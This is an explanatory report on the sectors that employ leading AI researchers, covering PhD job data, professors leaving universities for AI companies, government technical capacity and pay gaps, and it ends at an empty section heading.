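# Where elite AI researchers work: companies, universities and government

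## Who counts as an elite AI researcher and how their employers are counted

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the work of designing, training and studying computer programs that write text, produce software, recognize images or prove theorems. Companies, universities and governments all employ AI researchers, but most of the leading ones work for companies, fewer work for universities, and very few work for governments. Governments in the United States, Britain and China want to know what the newest systems can do, and sometimes want a say in whether a company may release them. A government without its own experts has to borrow them or rely on what the companies tell it.

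A model is a trained AI program. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training run adjusts step by step until the program performs well. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A frontier developer is a company that trains them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

### What researchers do, and why they go where the chips are

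At a frontier developer, researchers choose and clean the training data, design the model, train it on thousands of specialized chips, and then correct and test the result. The company decides how much of this they may publish. University researchers choose more of their own questions, publish what they find, and train the doctoral students whom companies later hire. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) note in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* that professors also do the less visible work of checking other people's claims through peer review, replication and independent evaluation, and that they can spend years on safety problems that commercial incentives may neglect.

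A government needs AI experts mainly to test models, write technical standards, advise officials and judge what the state should buy. In-house talent means technical experts the government employs directly, rather than contractors, advisers or company staff. Technical staff are the researchers and engineers who build and run tests. An AI office can have a large headcount but few technical staff, because the headcount also includes lawyers, policy officials and administrators.

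Computing power explains much of the pull of companies. Akcigit and colleagues trace the change to the years around 2012. ImageNet, a collection of millions of labeled images, had been available to researchers since 2009, and graphics chips had made it practical to train much larger neural networks on such collections. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network built by a Toronto professor and two of his students, won the yearly ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Five years later researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Models built on it improved steadily as developers added data and chips, which few universities could pay for. A large training run costs the same however many people use the model, so a company with customers can hope to recover the money, unlike a computer science department. Large technology companies also hold data from their own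 products that outsiders cannot get.

A researcher who wants to study the largest models has a practical reason to join a company, apart from the salary. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that researchers at less wealthy universities often make do with older models or the restricted free versions of newer ones.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI), attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 (91.6%) to industry alone. Staff at the research group Epoch AI pick the models by hand for technical advances, historical importance or heavy citation, so a different selection would give a somewhat different share.

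### Where to draw the line

An elite AI researcher is someone near the top of the field by some stated measure, and any count has to state that measure. Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, and the size of the group depends on who is counting. Stanford HAI, using data from the firm Zeki, counted 220,520 "top AI authors and inventors" in the United States in 2025. That group is too large to be an elite, and the dataset excludes China. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) uses a much smaller group, the 4,854 people who earned "AI-relevant" doctorates in mathematics and computer science at US universities, according to 2022 data. Most of them are not near the top of their field either.

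A common way to identify elite AI researchers is by their papers at leading conferences. Reviewers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three of the best-known machine learning conferences, reject many submissions, so acceptance is some evidence of quality, though weaker evidence than it was when these conferences accepted fewer papers. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, counted 12,026 papers at five leading conferences in 2024, against 1,206 in 2014 (when one of the five did not meet). Conference papers also partly measure access to equipment. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a strong correlation between participation in elite conferences and access to specialized hardware.

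A paper's citation count, the number of later papers that refer to it, is a more selective measure. But citations take years to accumulate, and citation counts favor researchers who publish openly, because nobody can cite a training method that a company keeps secret.

Ranking by pay can identify elite researchers who publish nothing, since an employer who offers someone several times the usual salary has presumably looked at their work. But pay also depends on what the employer can afford, and universities and government agencies follow salary scales that companies can ignore. A professor whose papers are widely read may therefore not rank near the top.

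The last common measure is a research post at a frontier developer. It includes the people who build the models, whether or not they publish. But it is nearly circular when used to study where elite researchers work, since everyone who meets the definition works for a company. A scientist who left OpenAI for a government laboratory would no longer count as elite unless the definition also included former posts.

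The AI Index shows how much the definition of "elite" matters. Nearly all of the elite work in industry if they are the people who make notable models, but companies come third if they are the people who publish. Universities produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, government institutions 12.4% and industry 11.5%. Industry accounts for only six of the 100 most-cited publications of that year.

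Part of that last result comes from how the papers are sorted. Google alone contributed to seven of the 100, more than the six credited to all of industry, because papers that companies write jointly with universities go into a separate category. The rest of the gap is real and reflects what companies choose to do with their results. Neither figure counts people, and models and papers are only indirect evidence of where the people who made them work.

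### What each kind of record misses

The main source on new computing PhDs is the Taulbee Survey, a questionnaire sent to university departments by the Computing Research Association, a body of North American computing departments and laboratories. For the latest edition, *Taulbee Survey 2025*, the association invited 226 academic units in the United States and Canada, and 141 replied. The year before, it invited 314 and 50% replied, so the response rate rose to 62% even though fewer units answered. Some units don't reply every year, and large research departments may report more regularly than small ones, so an apparent trend can reflect a change in who replied. The association now bases most of its trend figures on units that answered every year from 2020 to 2025.

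Departments also don't always know where their graduates work. The Computing Research Association's 2025 data have no employer type for 578 of the 2,093 people who received computing doctorates from the responding US units. These figures cover all computing doctorates, not only those in AI, and the survey records only a first job. The Survey of Earned Doctorates, a US government survey that asks graduates directly, gets more answers. Its response rate has been above 90% since 1957, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). But it reaches people as they finish their degrees, when some have plans rather than jobs.

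Tax and payroll records cover people for much longer. Akcigit and colleagues used them to track 42,000 AI researchers in the United States, starting with the names and institutions on published papers. For each author, they searched Census Bureau identity records for people of that name within 50 miles of the institution, and separately matched the institution to a list of employers. Where several people fitted, they looked for a payroll record that tied one of them to that employer within two years of the paper. The procedure matched 63% of paper-author pairs. It fails for people who live far from the institution they list, and works poorly for the 16% of authors whose first or last name appears in the database as a single letter.

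The study's data end in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. "Industry" in the study means every employer outside higher education, so it includes scientists at hospitals and would include any government scientists in the records. A move from a university to industry in the payroll data is therefore not necessarily a move to a technology company. The earnings leave out stock options that employees have not yet exercised, which may be worth a great deal at a fast-growing company. People enter the dataset only when they publish a first paper, so it excludes engineers who went straight to an AI developer and never published.

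Online CVs and professional profiles can cover engineers who have never published a paper, since they may still list an employer. But some people leave out short or awkward jobs, let their profiles go out of date, or have no profile at all. Checking profiles by hand is also slow. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) lists an earlier study by Abdalla and colleagues that used 78,187 papers about language processing but only 701 authors' CVs.

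Author lists are the easiest record to collect, but the result can depend on the counting rule. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found that 27.65% of the natural language processing papers in its collection had at least one author from industry, while 2.68% had authors from industry only. The same papers could therefore be used to argue that companies dominate the field or that they hardly figure in it. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that academics usually come first on joint papers at two leading conferences, so counting by first author favors universities. That study used software to extract affiliations from PDF files and warns that the software misses some. Stanford HAI's sector shares exclude all publications with unknown affiliations.

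Papers that announce new models can list hundreds of authors without separating the people who designed the model from those who helped for a week. A company can also list only its own name as the author.

A larger problem is that any count based on papers tends to understate how many leading researchers companies employ. Akcigit and colleagues show that researchers who move from a university to a company publish far less afterwards. Those who stop publishing are no longer counted, and the error grows as companies become more secretive.

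Researchers in secret government work are missing from the counts more completely, because they seldom publish and may not be free to describe their jobs online. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) releases monthly data on federal civilian employees, but its *Data Sources* page lists the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence among the exceptions. No public record shows how many AI researchers these agencies employ, so the finding that governments have very few elite researchers covers only the staff whom outsiders can see.

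### What a government needs in order to evaluate or direct

Evaluating a model means testing what it can do, what harm it could cause and how well its safeguards hold. Directing means deciding what a developer may train, release or sell, and checking that it complies.

Governments need different resources to evaluate AI models than to direct their developers. To test whether a model could help someone break into a power company's network, officials need people who can set up a realistic test and draw out abilities that the model does not show at first. They also need enough computing time and access to the model, preferably including a version without its safeguards. If the developer cooperates, they need no law. To forbid a release, a minister needs a statute that allows it, but no technical expertise. Deciding which models the order should cover, or checking whether the developer has obeyed,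 again requires evaluation by the government's own experts or outside ones.

Five facts about a government body give a fair idea of how much of this it can do.

1. Technical staff. The useful number is how many researchers and engineers build and run tests, where they worked before, and how long they stay.

2. Access to models. A body may see a model only when the public does, or it may carry out pre-deployment testing, which is testing by outsiders before the developer releases the model. It may have an ordinary customer's connection or something much closer to the weights. Published information is a poor substitute, since developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, which, as Stanford HAI notes, limits outside audits. Some models may never reach the public. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*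 (2026), 20 participants gave a clear view on what companies would do with models able to carry out AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected public release. That is a small group and a forecast, but a body that tests only products on sale would not see such models at all.

3. Money. The budget has to cover computing as well as salaries, and a grant that runs out after a year makes it hard to recruit anyone with a secure job elsewhere.

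4. Legal power. Some bodies can demand a model or block its release. Others can only ask, and a developer that dislikes the terms can decline.

5. Independence. A body can depend too much on the developers, for example if they may withdraw access after an unwelcome result or if its staff expect to work for them next. It can also depend too much on its own government, if a minister can dismiss its head or hold back what the testers found.

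## Where new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada take jobs

New PhDs are seldom elite researchers by any of the measures above, but companies compete early for the best of them. Stanford HAI uses the Taulbee Survey to track what kind of employer hired new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada each year from 2010 to 2024. In 2010, companies and universities hired almost equal numbers. By 2022, companies were hiring more than three times as many as universities, and then the balance began to shift back toward universities.

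| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 (49%) | 72 (47%) | 6 (4%) | 154 |
| 2015 | 77 (63%) | 42 (34%) | 4 (3%) | 123 |
| 2020 | 153 (70%) | 61 (28%) | 5 (2%) | 219 |
| 2022 | 280 (77%) | 79 (22%) | 3 (1%) | 362 |
| 2023 | 278 (72%) | 103 (27%) | 7 (2%) | 388 |
| 2024 | 288 (65%) | 145 (33%) | 9 (2%) | 442 |

Stanford HAI's chart has no labels for government, so the government column is what remains of each total after subtracting industry and academia.

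### The turn towards academia after 2022

Between 2022 and 2024 the total rose by 80, or 22%. Of the extra graduates, 66 (about 83%) went to academia, eight to industry and six to government. Because the number going to industry was nearly flat, industry's share fell from 77% to 65%. Stanford HAI's headline, that the share going to industry "has stayed flat" and that all of the growth went to academia, is therefore loosely worded.

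The same chapter gives two figures for the share of graduates who went into industry in 2024, 65% and 62.75%, and both are correct. The first is 288 of the 442 graduates who went to one of the three sectors. The total for the second also includes graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or had some other status. There must have been 17 of them, since 288 is 62.75% of 459.

Some of the shift away from industry could come from a change in which departments replied, since the Computing Research Association heard from 182 academic units in 2022 and only 157 in 2024. The association also reports on a fixed group of 63 units, though for all computing PhDs and not only those in AI. In that group, industry's share of US graduates with known jobs fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, so the change in respondents does not explain the whole shift.

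The shift toward academia may already be over. According to the Computing Research Association, industry's share in the fixed group rose back to 61.4% in 2025, while academia's fell from 40.1% to 33.1%. AI graduates may have behaved differently from the rest of computing that year. But Stanford HAI's suggestion that the earlier figures challenge the story of a "brain drain" from universities is based on two years of first jobs, and the newer data for the wider field show the opposite trend.

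### Where PhDs are three years later

First jobs can mislead, because many people who start in a temporary university post later leave for a company. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026), a discussion paper from the Berlin economics institute RFBerlin, follows researchers for longer. It matches people who published at 89 computer science conferences from 2000 to 2023, by name and affiliation, to online professional profiles gathered by the firm Revelio Labs. The resulting sample covers all of computer science and includes about 150,000 people worldwide who listed at least one degree and one job. About 45% of them had lived or worked in the United States.

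About 61% of people who finished a PhD in 2005 worked in academia three years later, compared with 47% of the class of 2020. The share in tenure-track jobs, which can lead to a permanent professorship, fell from 26% to 15%, while the share at six large technology firms (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5% to 11%. The shift was slightly sharper among graduates of the top 50 computer science departments, so companies were also hiring people whom universities wanted. The six firms don't include OpenAI or Anthropic, so 11% is a low estimate of the share at leading AI companies.

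Each AI conference paper that a PhD student published before graduating was associated with an increase of about 0.7 percentage points in the chance of a first job at one of these firms, or 9% of the average chance. PhDs with AI papers were less likely than others to start on the tenure track, while those with papers in other areas of computer science were more likely to. The link between AI papers and jobs at these firms could mean that the firms use papers to find talent, or only that people who want to work for them choose to write AI papers.

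To separate the two, Miserocchi and colleagues used the ICLR conference, which publishes the papers it rejects along with the referees' scores. Papers with middling scores might be accepted or rejected. They studied authors who first submitted between 2017 and 2020 and did not already work for one of the six firms. They compared accepted authors with rejected ones, giving more weight to the rejected authors who most resembled the accepted ones in scores, age, education and job history. An acceptance raised the chance of working for one of the firms by 2.9 percentage points a year later, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that.

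The effect was largest for students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a PhD), at 9.4 points after three years. Among them, men moved to the large firms, while women with an accepted paper became more likely to get a tenure-track job. The estimates for women rest on only 728 people. Even after the weighting, accepted papers had slightly higher average scores than rejected ones, so some of the effect may come from better research rather than acceptance itself.

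Five years after moving to the six firms, researchers were publishing about 46% fewer AI papers a year than they would have if they had followed the path of those who took tenure-track jobs. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate the total loss at roughly 1,050 AI papers a year, but they treat this figure with caution because researchers may publish unusually heavily just before they move. The AI papers they published after moving were more likely to be among the most cited. Security and robotics, which both produce independent work on whether systems are safe, were among the areas with the largest declines.

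The study only covers classes that graduated by 2020, before the Taulbee figures changed direction, so it can't confirm or refute a reversal. It does show that the earlier movement towards companies was still visible three years after graduation.

### Why more graduates went to universities

The AI Index chart does not separate postdocs from professors, but the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) does in its Survey of Earned Doctorates. The survey's yearly table of graduates' plans, *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex*, covers all computing PhDs. Its percentages convert to approximate numbers of people.

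Postdocs account for about half of the increase in new computing PhDs taking academic jobs. By NCSES's figures, the number with a definite postdoc rose from about 324 in 2022 to 442 in 2024, while the number with another definite academic job rose from about 259 to 386. NCSES's *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows* (2026) reports that the number of postdocs across science, engineering and health also rose in 2024, by 6.1% to a record 69,877. The rise in computing postdocs is weak evidence of a lasting return to academia, because a postdoc ends after a few years and the holder may then join a company.

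The other half is better evidence of a real reversal, since about 61% of the academic jobs in 2024 were on the tenure track. Universities may not be able to keep hiring at that rate. In the Computing Research Association's fixed group of departments, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6% in 2025, although departments expected to hire more the following year.

Federal figures are also consistent with weaker hiring by companies. About 980 new computing PhDs had definite jobs outside academia in 2022, and about the same number did in 2023, according to NCSES's table for that year. The number fell to about 890 in 2024. From 2022 to 2024, the number still looking for a job or a place to study rose from about 370 to 500. A growing preference for universities would not obviously explain why so many more graduates were left without a post. In AI itself, companies hired slightly more graduates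 in 2024 than in 2022, but demand did not keep up with the growing supply. The rebound in computing as a whole in 2025 looks like the end of a temporary dip.

Visa limits do not appear to explain much of the turn. US universities are exempt from the yearly cap on H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners, so a graduate who cannot get a visa through a company may still get one through a university. If this explained much of the turn, foreign graduates would be unusually common in academic posts, but they are not. NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments, by major field of doctorate* counts 1,584 computing PhDs of 2024 with definite plans in the United States. NCSES's *U.S. citizen and permanent resident research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments* includes 622 of them. About 42% of those 622 were going to industry,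 compared with 53% of the other 962, nearly all of whom held temporary visas.

The mix of graduates also didn't change enough to matter. Temporary visa holders made up 60.2% of new computing PhDs in 2022 and 57.7% in 2024, according to two editions of NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*. The share taking industry jobs is 11 points higher among visa holders than among other graduates, so this drop would lower industry's overall share by only about 0.3 points. Figures for a single year can't rule out that tighter visa rules changed what foreign graduates chose between 2022 and 2024.

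More postdocs and slow company hiring are the best-supported explanations, and neither implies that universities have become more attractive to graduates again. Competition for graduates may also increase. Among units that reported in both years, the Computing Research Association found 14.4% more doctorates in 2025 than in 2024 but 12.8% fewer new doctoral students, and it expects fewer graduates in the early 2030s.

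### Nine people a year in government

Governments hired nine of the new AI PhDs of 2024, the most in any year of the series. From 2010 to 2024, they hired 77 of the 3,391 graduates who went to one of the three sectors, or about five a year. Government's share was nearly 5% from 2010 to 2014, but it later fell because the number of graduates almost tripled while the number governments hired hardly changed. Stanford HAI describes a gradual increase from 0.7% in 2021 to 2% in 2024, but the numbers are so small that one office hiring four or five people can create such a trend.

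The true number is probably higher, though not by much. Half of the units invited in 2024 did not reply, and if their graduates joined governments at the same rate, the total would be about 18. In the federal survey, which has a much higher response rate, only 2.4% of the 2024 computing PhDs with definite jobs were going to any government. That is about 31 people across all specialties, which gives a rough ceiling for AI. The figure excludes people who took postdocs at government laboratories or found jobs later. Neither survey shows which agencies the recruits joined, or whether any of them test frontier AI.

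Both surveys also miss several kinds of people whom an AI testing team might want. Someone who works for a company for five years and then joins a government is still counted under industry. The Taulbee Survey goes to computing departments, so it omits people who moved into AI from doctorates in physics, statistics or neuroscience. It also omits people without PhDs, who can be strong researchers. In Miserocchi and colleagues' sample, 44% of the published authors listed no doctorate. Stanford HAI counts nearly 95,000 master's graduates in AI software-related subjects in the United States in 2024, against about 6,000 PhDs. The figure of nine therefore measures direct recruitment from AI doctorates, and is a poor guide to how many experts governments employ.

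Citizenship rules narrow the choice further. Most US federal civil service jobs require US citizenship, and the security clearances needed for classified work do too, with rare exceptions. Of those who earned PhDs in AI software-related subjects in 2024, 55% were not US residents. Companies and universities could recruit from all 442 graduates in the Taulbee series, but if the same share of them were not US residents, only about 200 were potentially eligible for these government jobs, and fewer once permanent residents without citizenship are excluded.

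NCSES's *Postgraduation plans of research doctorate recipients, by ethnicity, race, and citizenship status* shows that, across all fields, 9.8% of citizens and permanent residents with definite jobs in 2024 were going to work for a government, compared with 3.8% of temporary visa holders.

Still, citizenship explains only part of the shortage. Governments hired 7.8% of new PhDs with definite jobs across all fields, but 2.4% of those in computing. About 60% of the computing PhDs with definite jobs in the United States were neither citizens nor permanent residents. If computing PhDs had joined governments at the same rates as PhDs of the same citizenship status across all fields, the computing figure would have been about 6%. Most of the gap between 7.8% and 2.4% must therefore have some other cause, and company salaries are an obvious candidate.

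## Professors who leave universities for companies

Companies hire experienced professors as well as new PhDs. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, counted 211 AI professors at North American universities who went into business between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs at companies and 62 founded AI startups. All were tenured or on the tenure track, and 70 kept their university posts.

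Gofman and Jin found the professors through LinkedIn. At four universities they checked, their search had found an average of 71% of the AI faculty, so the true number of departures is probably higher. One professor left in 2004 and 40 left in 2018. Over the whole period, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12. Carnegie Mellon University lost 16 professors, all tenured.

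At universities that lost AI professors to companies, those who left accounted for about 5% of AI professors' citations between 2005 and 2011, and almost 19% in 2018. Part of that rise may be due to universities losing more than one professor in the same year, since the 40 who left in 2018 came from 21 universities.

### The effect on students' startups

Gofman and Jin could not observe what students learned, so they counted the AI startups that students later founded. Their sample has 504 founders who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018. For each university and graduating class, they calculated the average share of AI faculty who had left per year over the previous six years. They then estimated this equation:

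ln(1 + AI founders) = university effect + year effect + β × share of AI faculty lost + φ × department rank + error

The university effect controls for anything permanent about a university, such as being near Silicon Valley, and the year effect controls for anything that affected all universities at once. β would then be negative if a university produced fewer founders than usual after losing more professors than usual.

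For tenured professors, β was about −2.6, so a rise of two percentage points (one standard deviation) in the yearly share of faculty lost was associated with about 5% fewer founders. The average class produced only 0.67 AI founders, so the loss comes to less than one founder for every ten classes. Departures of untenured professors had no detectable effect.

The effect on funding was larger. Students' AI startups raised about 20% less in their early rounds, or $1.66 million less on average, where departures of tenured professors four to six years before graduation were one standard deviation higher.

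Gofman and Jin could not remove professors at random, so they had to rule out other reasons why a university might both lose professors and produce fewer founders. A general decline at the university should also have reduced other software startups, but those showed no effect. A local slump is also unlikely, because 87% of the founders started their companies in a different city. Good students did not seem to stay away either, judging by where 424 winners of prestigious PhD fellowships enrolled.

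These checks don't rule out problems confined to a university's AI group, which wouldn't affect startups in other fields. Companies might also hire a university's professors first and its AI students later, and students with good job offers have less reason to start companies. Gofman and Jin think a lag of four to six years is too long for this to explain the effect. They attribute it to lost teaching, because the effect was largest when professors left before students enrolled. That explanation fits master's students better than PhD students, many of whom would already have started when the professor left. A causal effect is plausible, but the study's design can't establish one.

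The damage may also depend on whether the university fills the professor's post. Gofman (2021), in *The AI brain drain*, reported that professors who kept a university post while working in industry did more harm than those who left completely, possibly because they held a post that someone else could have filled. When a university hired a replacement with similar credentials, he found no measurable effect on startups. This is weak evidence that there was no effect, because the study had so few departures to divide into groups.

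### Payroll records for 42,000 researchers

Akcigit and colleagues assembled tax and payroll data that cover far more people than a search for professors can. They count someone as an AI researcher if the field that person has published most in is AI or a related subject, such as data science. They treat a person's best-paid job as the main one, and record a move when someone whose main job was recently at a university now has one with another kind of employer.

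Under the study's broad definition, industry had 48% of these researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019. Its share of AI papers rose much less, from 27% to 32%.

The yearly rate of moves out of universities rose from 2.2% to 3.4% during the 2010s and early 2020s. Most who left were young. In 2021, 6.6% of university researchers under 40 left for industry, compared with 1.1% of older ones. But "academia" in these data includes PhD students on a university payroll, so a student who publishes a paper and then takes a first job at Google counts as having left. The rate for established professors is probably closer to 1.1%.

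Researchers' destinations also changed after 2017. Among researchers under 40, the yearly rate of moves to firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for all other employers stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues connect this with the arrival of the transformer in 2017. The timing fits, but the age cutoff may exaggerate the change. Google, founded in 1998, turned 20 in 2018, so moves there may have counted toward the older group only from that year.

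Researchers under 30 went mostly into technical services and the information sector, where the big technology firms are. Those over 45 were more likely to go into health care, so a rising industry share doesn't mean that every senior researcher who leaves a university joins a frontier developer.

The industry workforce also became younger and more international. Its median age fell from 39 to 37, while the median in academia stayed at 42. The share of industry researchers born in the United States fell from 51% in 2001–2010 to 45% in 2011–2021, and researchers from China and India made up most of the difference.

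### Papers and patents after a move

Akcigit and colleagues measured how a move to industry changes a researcher's output by comparing people who left a university for industry with people of the same age and field who changed universities. Both groups were willing to change jobs, which makes them more alike than people who moved and people who stayed put would be. The comparison covers moves between 2004 and 2018 and includes only people who stayed in their new sector for several years.

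Three years after moving to industry, professors were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison group's trend. They had averaged 2.09 papers a year before the move, so this is a drop to roughly 0.7. Their chance of publishing anything in a given year fell by 30 percentage points, from 65%.

Patents per researcher rose by 530%, but from a very low base, going from 0.06 a year to about 0.38. The chance that a researcher patented anything in a given year rose only from about 4% to 10%. The 530% estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from about twice the original rate to 18 times that rate.

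In absolute terms, the average mover published about 1.4 fewer papers a year and gained about a third of a patent. Neither figure measures how much research these people did. Companies have more reason than universities to patent an idea and less reason to publish it, and some professors may move to industry because they are tired of writing papers. The fall in publishing itself seems real, since Miserocchi and colleagues also found a large drop using different data.

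### Leaves, second jobs and returns

A professor can work for a company without resigning. Yann LeCun ran Facebook's AI research from 2013 while remaining a professor at New York University. In the payroll data, 9.9% of university AI researchers held a second job outside higher education in 2001–2016, and 11.5% did in 2017–2021. The true rates are higher, because consulting fees don't appear in these records.

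According to *AI Faculty Shortages*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, some professors with dual posts spend a tenth or a fifth of their time at the company and others spend nearly all of it there, with newer arrangements tending towards the latter. Professors who spoke to Fortune in 2025 disagreed about whether dual posts were becoming rarer. Bari of New York University said they were, because companies now offer millions of dollars for a full-time commitment.

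Several prominent moves in 2026 began as leaves of absence. The economists Chad Jones and Anton Korinek went to Anthropic, the economist Alex Imas to Google and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to OpenAI, according to a Washington Post story that Jewish World Review reprinted. The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026) names Jones and Andrew Hall as two professors away from Stanford's business school this year. None of these people would appear in a count of machine learning faculty, so such counts now miss some of the professors companies are recruiting.

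Computer scientists are leaving too. 张 summarizes The Information's reporting on several of them in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta in July 2026, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind in March on sabbatical. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, expects most colleagues on leave to stay in industry because they would lose its computing power if they returned.

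Four leading AI companies employ at least 80 current or former professors, according to a rough count by The Atlantic cited in 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). Ben Levinstein, a philosopher at the University of Illinois, went to Anthropic on leave and then decided to give up his university post in the fall of 2026, according to Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026).

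Some researchers return to universities. In the payroll data, about 70% of those who left universities were still in industry five years later, so up to about 30% may have returned. CSET cites a 2020 survey of 105 computing departments in which 32% had lost faculty to industry and 38% had hired faculty from it. These figures count departments rather than people, and some of those hired from industry may never have been professors before. The survey also predates the current competition for AI researchers.

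### The case that departures do harm

Critics of the departures worry about their effect on open research and teaching. Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college, argues that moves to companies with closed models weaken the West in open-source AI, where Chinese models are the main competition. Before Koyejo left Stanford, one of his doctoral students had developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model. Gonzalez doubts that professors will continue to spend time in industry and then bring what they learn back to the classroom.

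When professors leave for AI companies, governments lose potential advisers who are independent of those companies. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that society may lose the expertise to govern what AI companies build. The experts whom officials do find may work for one of these companies. Jones, for example, joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI while working for Anthropic, which said he was serving as an independent expert. He may give the same advice he would have given as a full-time professor, but anyone who wants an opinion on Anthropic's models has reason to ask someone else as well.

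Company researchers may also be unable to publish important findings. Employees of social media companies have alleged, or leaked evidence, that their employers withheld research on harm to users.

Some safety research is hard to do outside companies. When the Berkeley professor Anca Dragan joined Google DeepMind, she wanted the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research requires. A move like hers can make a company's models safer while leaving the government with one fewer independent expert to consult.

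### Too few professors or too few posts

CSET disputes the idea that companies are the main reason universities lack AI teachers. Between 2011 and 2020, the number of students in the computing departments it examined tripled, from 60,661 to 182,262, while the number of faculty grew by 43% and the number of tenure-track faculty by only 27%. Unmet demand could be large. Inside Higher Ed reported, for example, that more than 7,500 incoming students had applied to the University of Washington's computing school, which was likely to have room for about 550.

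CSET argues that companies were not draining the supply of professors, because universities did not find it harder to fill vacancies. Departments filled 70% to 80% of tenure-track openings in most years after 2008, and AI specialists made up 26% of hires in 2019 although only 18% of openings were in AI and related areas. Industry's share of faculty departures stayed between 11% and 18% for nearly two decades. Interest in academic work also remained high. Of 398 AI doctoral students who answered a 2020 survey, 71% were interested in academic research careers, and about 65% in research at government laboratories and agencies. CSET argues instead that universities created too few posts, often because their budgets were rigid.

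The evidence for a shortage of posts is good, but it doesn't show that poaching was harmless. Most of the figures cover all of computer science, so a surge of departures from AI could easily go unnoticed. If the share of departing professors who join companies stays steady while more professors leave overall, the number joining companies still grows. A department that replaces a leading AI professor with a beginner has filled its vacancy, but Gofman found that replacements of lower standing made the effect on startups worse. CSET's figures end in 2020, so they can't show whether poaching matters more now.

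For a government seeking advice, who holds university posts matters more than how many are filled. CSET estimated that at least 900 tenure-track professors in the United States could supervise doctoral research in AI. Losing a few dozen of them a year would hardly affect undergraduate teaching, but it could remove much of the expertise in a narrow area such as testing the newest models.

### Whether stars matter

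Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders think universities should not try to win back star researchers. Their essay first appeared in Nature, and Schneier on Security republished it in March 2026 as *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*. They argue that teams do the most important science, citing a study of papers from 1900 to 2011 in which larger collaborations had more impact, and noting that thousands of people contributed to discoveries such as gravitational waves. They want universities to spread salaries more evenly, raise the pay of doctoral students and postdocs, and compete by offering intellectual freedom and public purpose.

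Several readers disagreed in the comments. One compared leading researchers to the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo, who is worth a high salary even in a team sport because he improves everyone around him. This reader had seen better teamwork in a company laboratory than at an elite university, and suspected that people leave for cutting-edge work as well as money. Another argued that only individual excellence produces something truly new, and that the grant system drives out the people who have it.

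The Ronaldo comparison exposes a gap in the essay. A good leader may be the reason a strong team formed, so the fact that large teams write influential papers doesn't show that their leaders are interchangeable. Gofman and Jin also found that departures from the ten highest-ranked computing departments had the largest effect on startups, which suggests that some professors matter more than others. The essay itself cites a model in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than researchers with ten years' experience and average citations.

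Schneier and Sanders have stronger evidence for their argument about what universities can offer. They cite studies finding that company research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries roughly 20% lower than similar jobs that forbid it. Some researchers will evidently accept less money for the freedom to publish, but a 20% difference covers only a small part of the gap between university and company pay at the top of the field.

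## The pay gap between companies, universities and government

Akcigit and colleagues matched payroll records to published AI researchers, providing the best measure of how far pay has diverged at the top. Adjusted for inflation to 2015 dollars, annual pay at the 99th percentile in industry rose from about $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021. At universities, it rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap therefore grew slightly more than fivefold, from $294,000 to about $1.55 million. Among scientists in all fields, the same gap grew by 75%.

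The figures are the minimum earnings for what the study calls the top 1%, so most researchers in that group earned more. As before, the data cover published researchers in the United States, and "industry" means every employer outside higher education.

Typical earnings differ much less between sectors than top earnings do. In 2011–2021, men averaged $158,000 a year in industry and $93,000 at universities, while women averaged $113,000 and $77,000. The university averages are low partly because they include doctoral students on the payroll. AI researchers who moved from a university to industry later earned 63% more than those who moved between universities. For scientists in general, the difference was 23%.

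### Reported offers and confirmed pay

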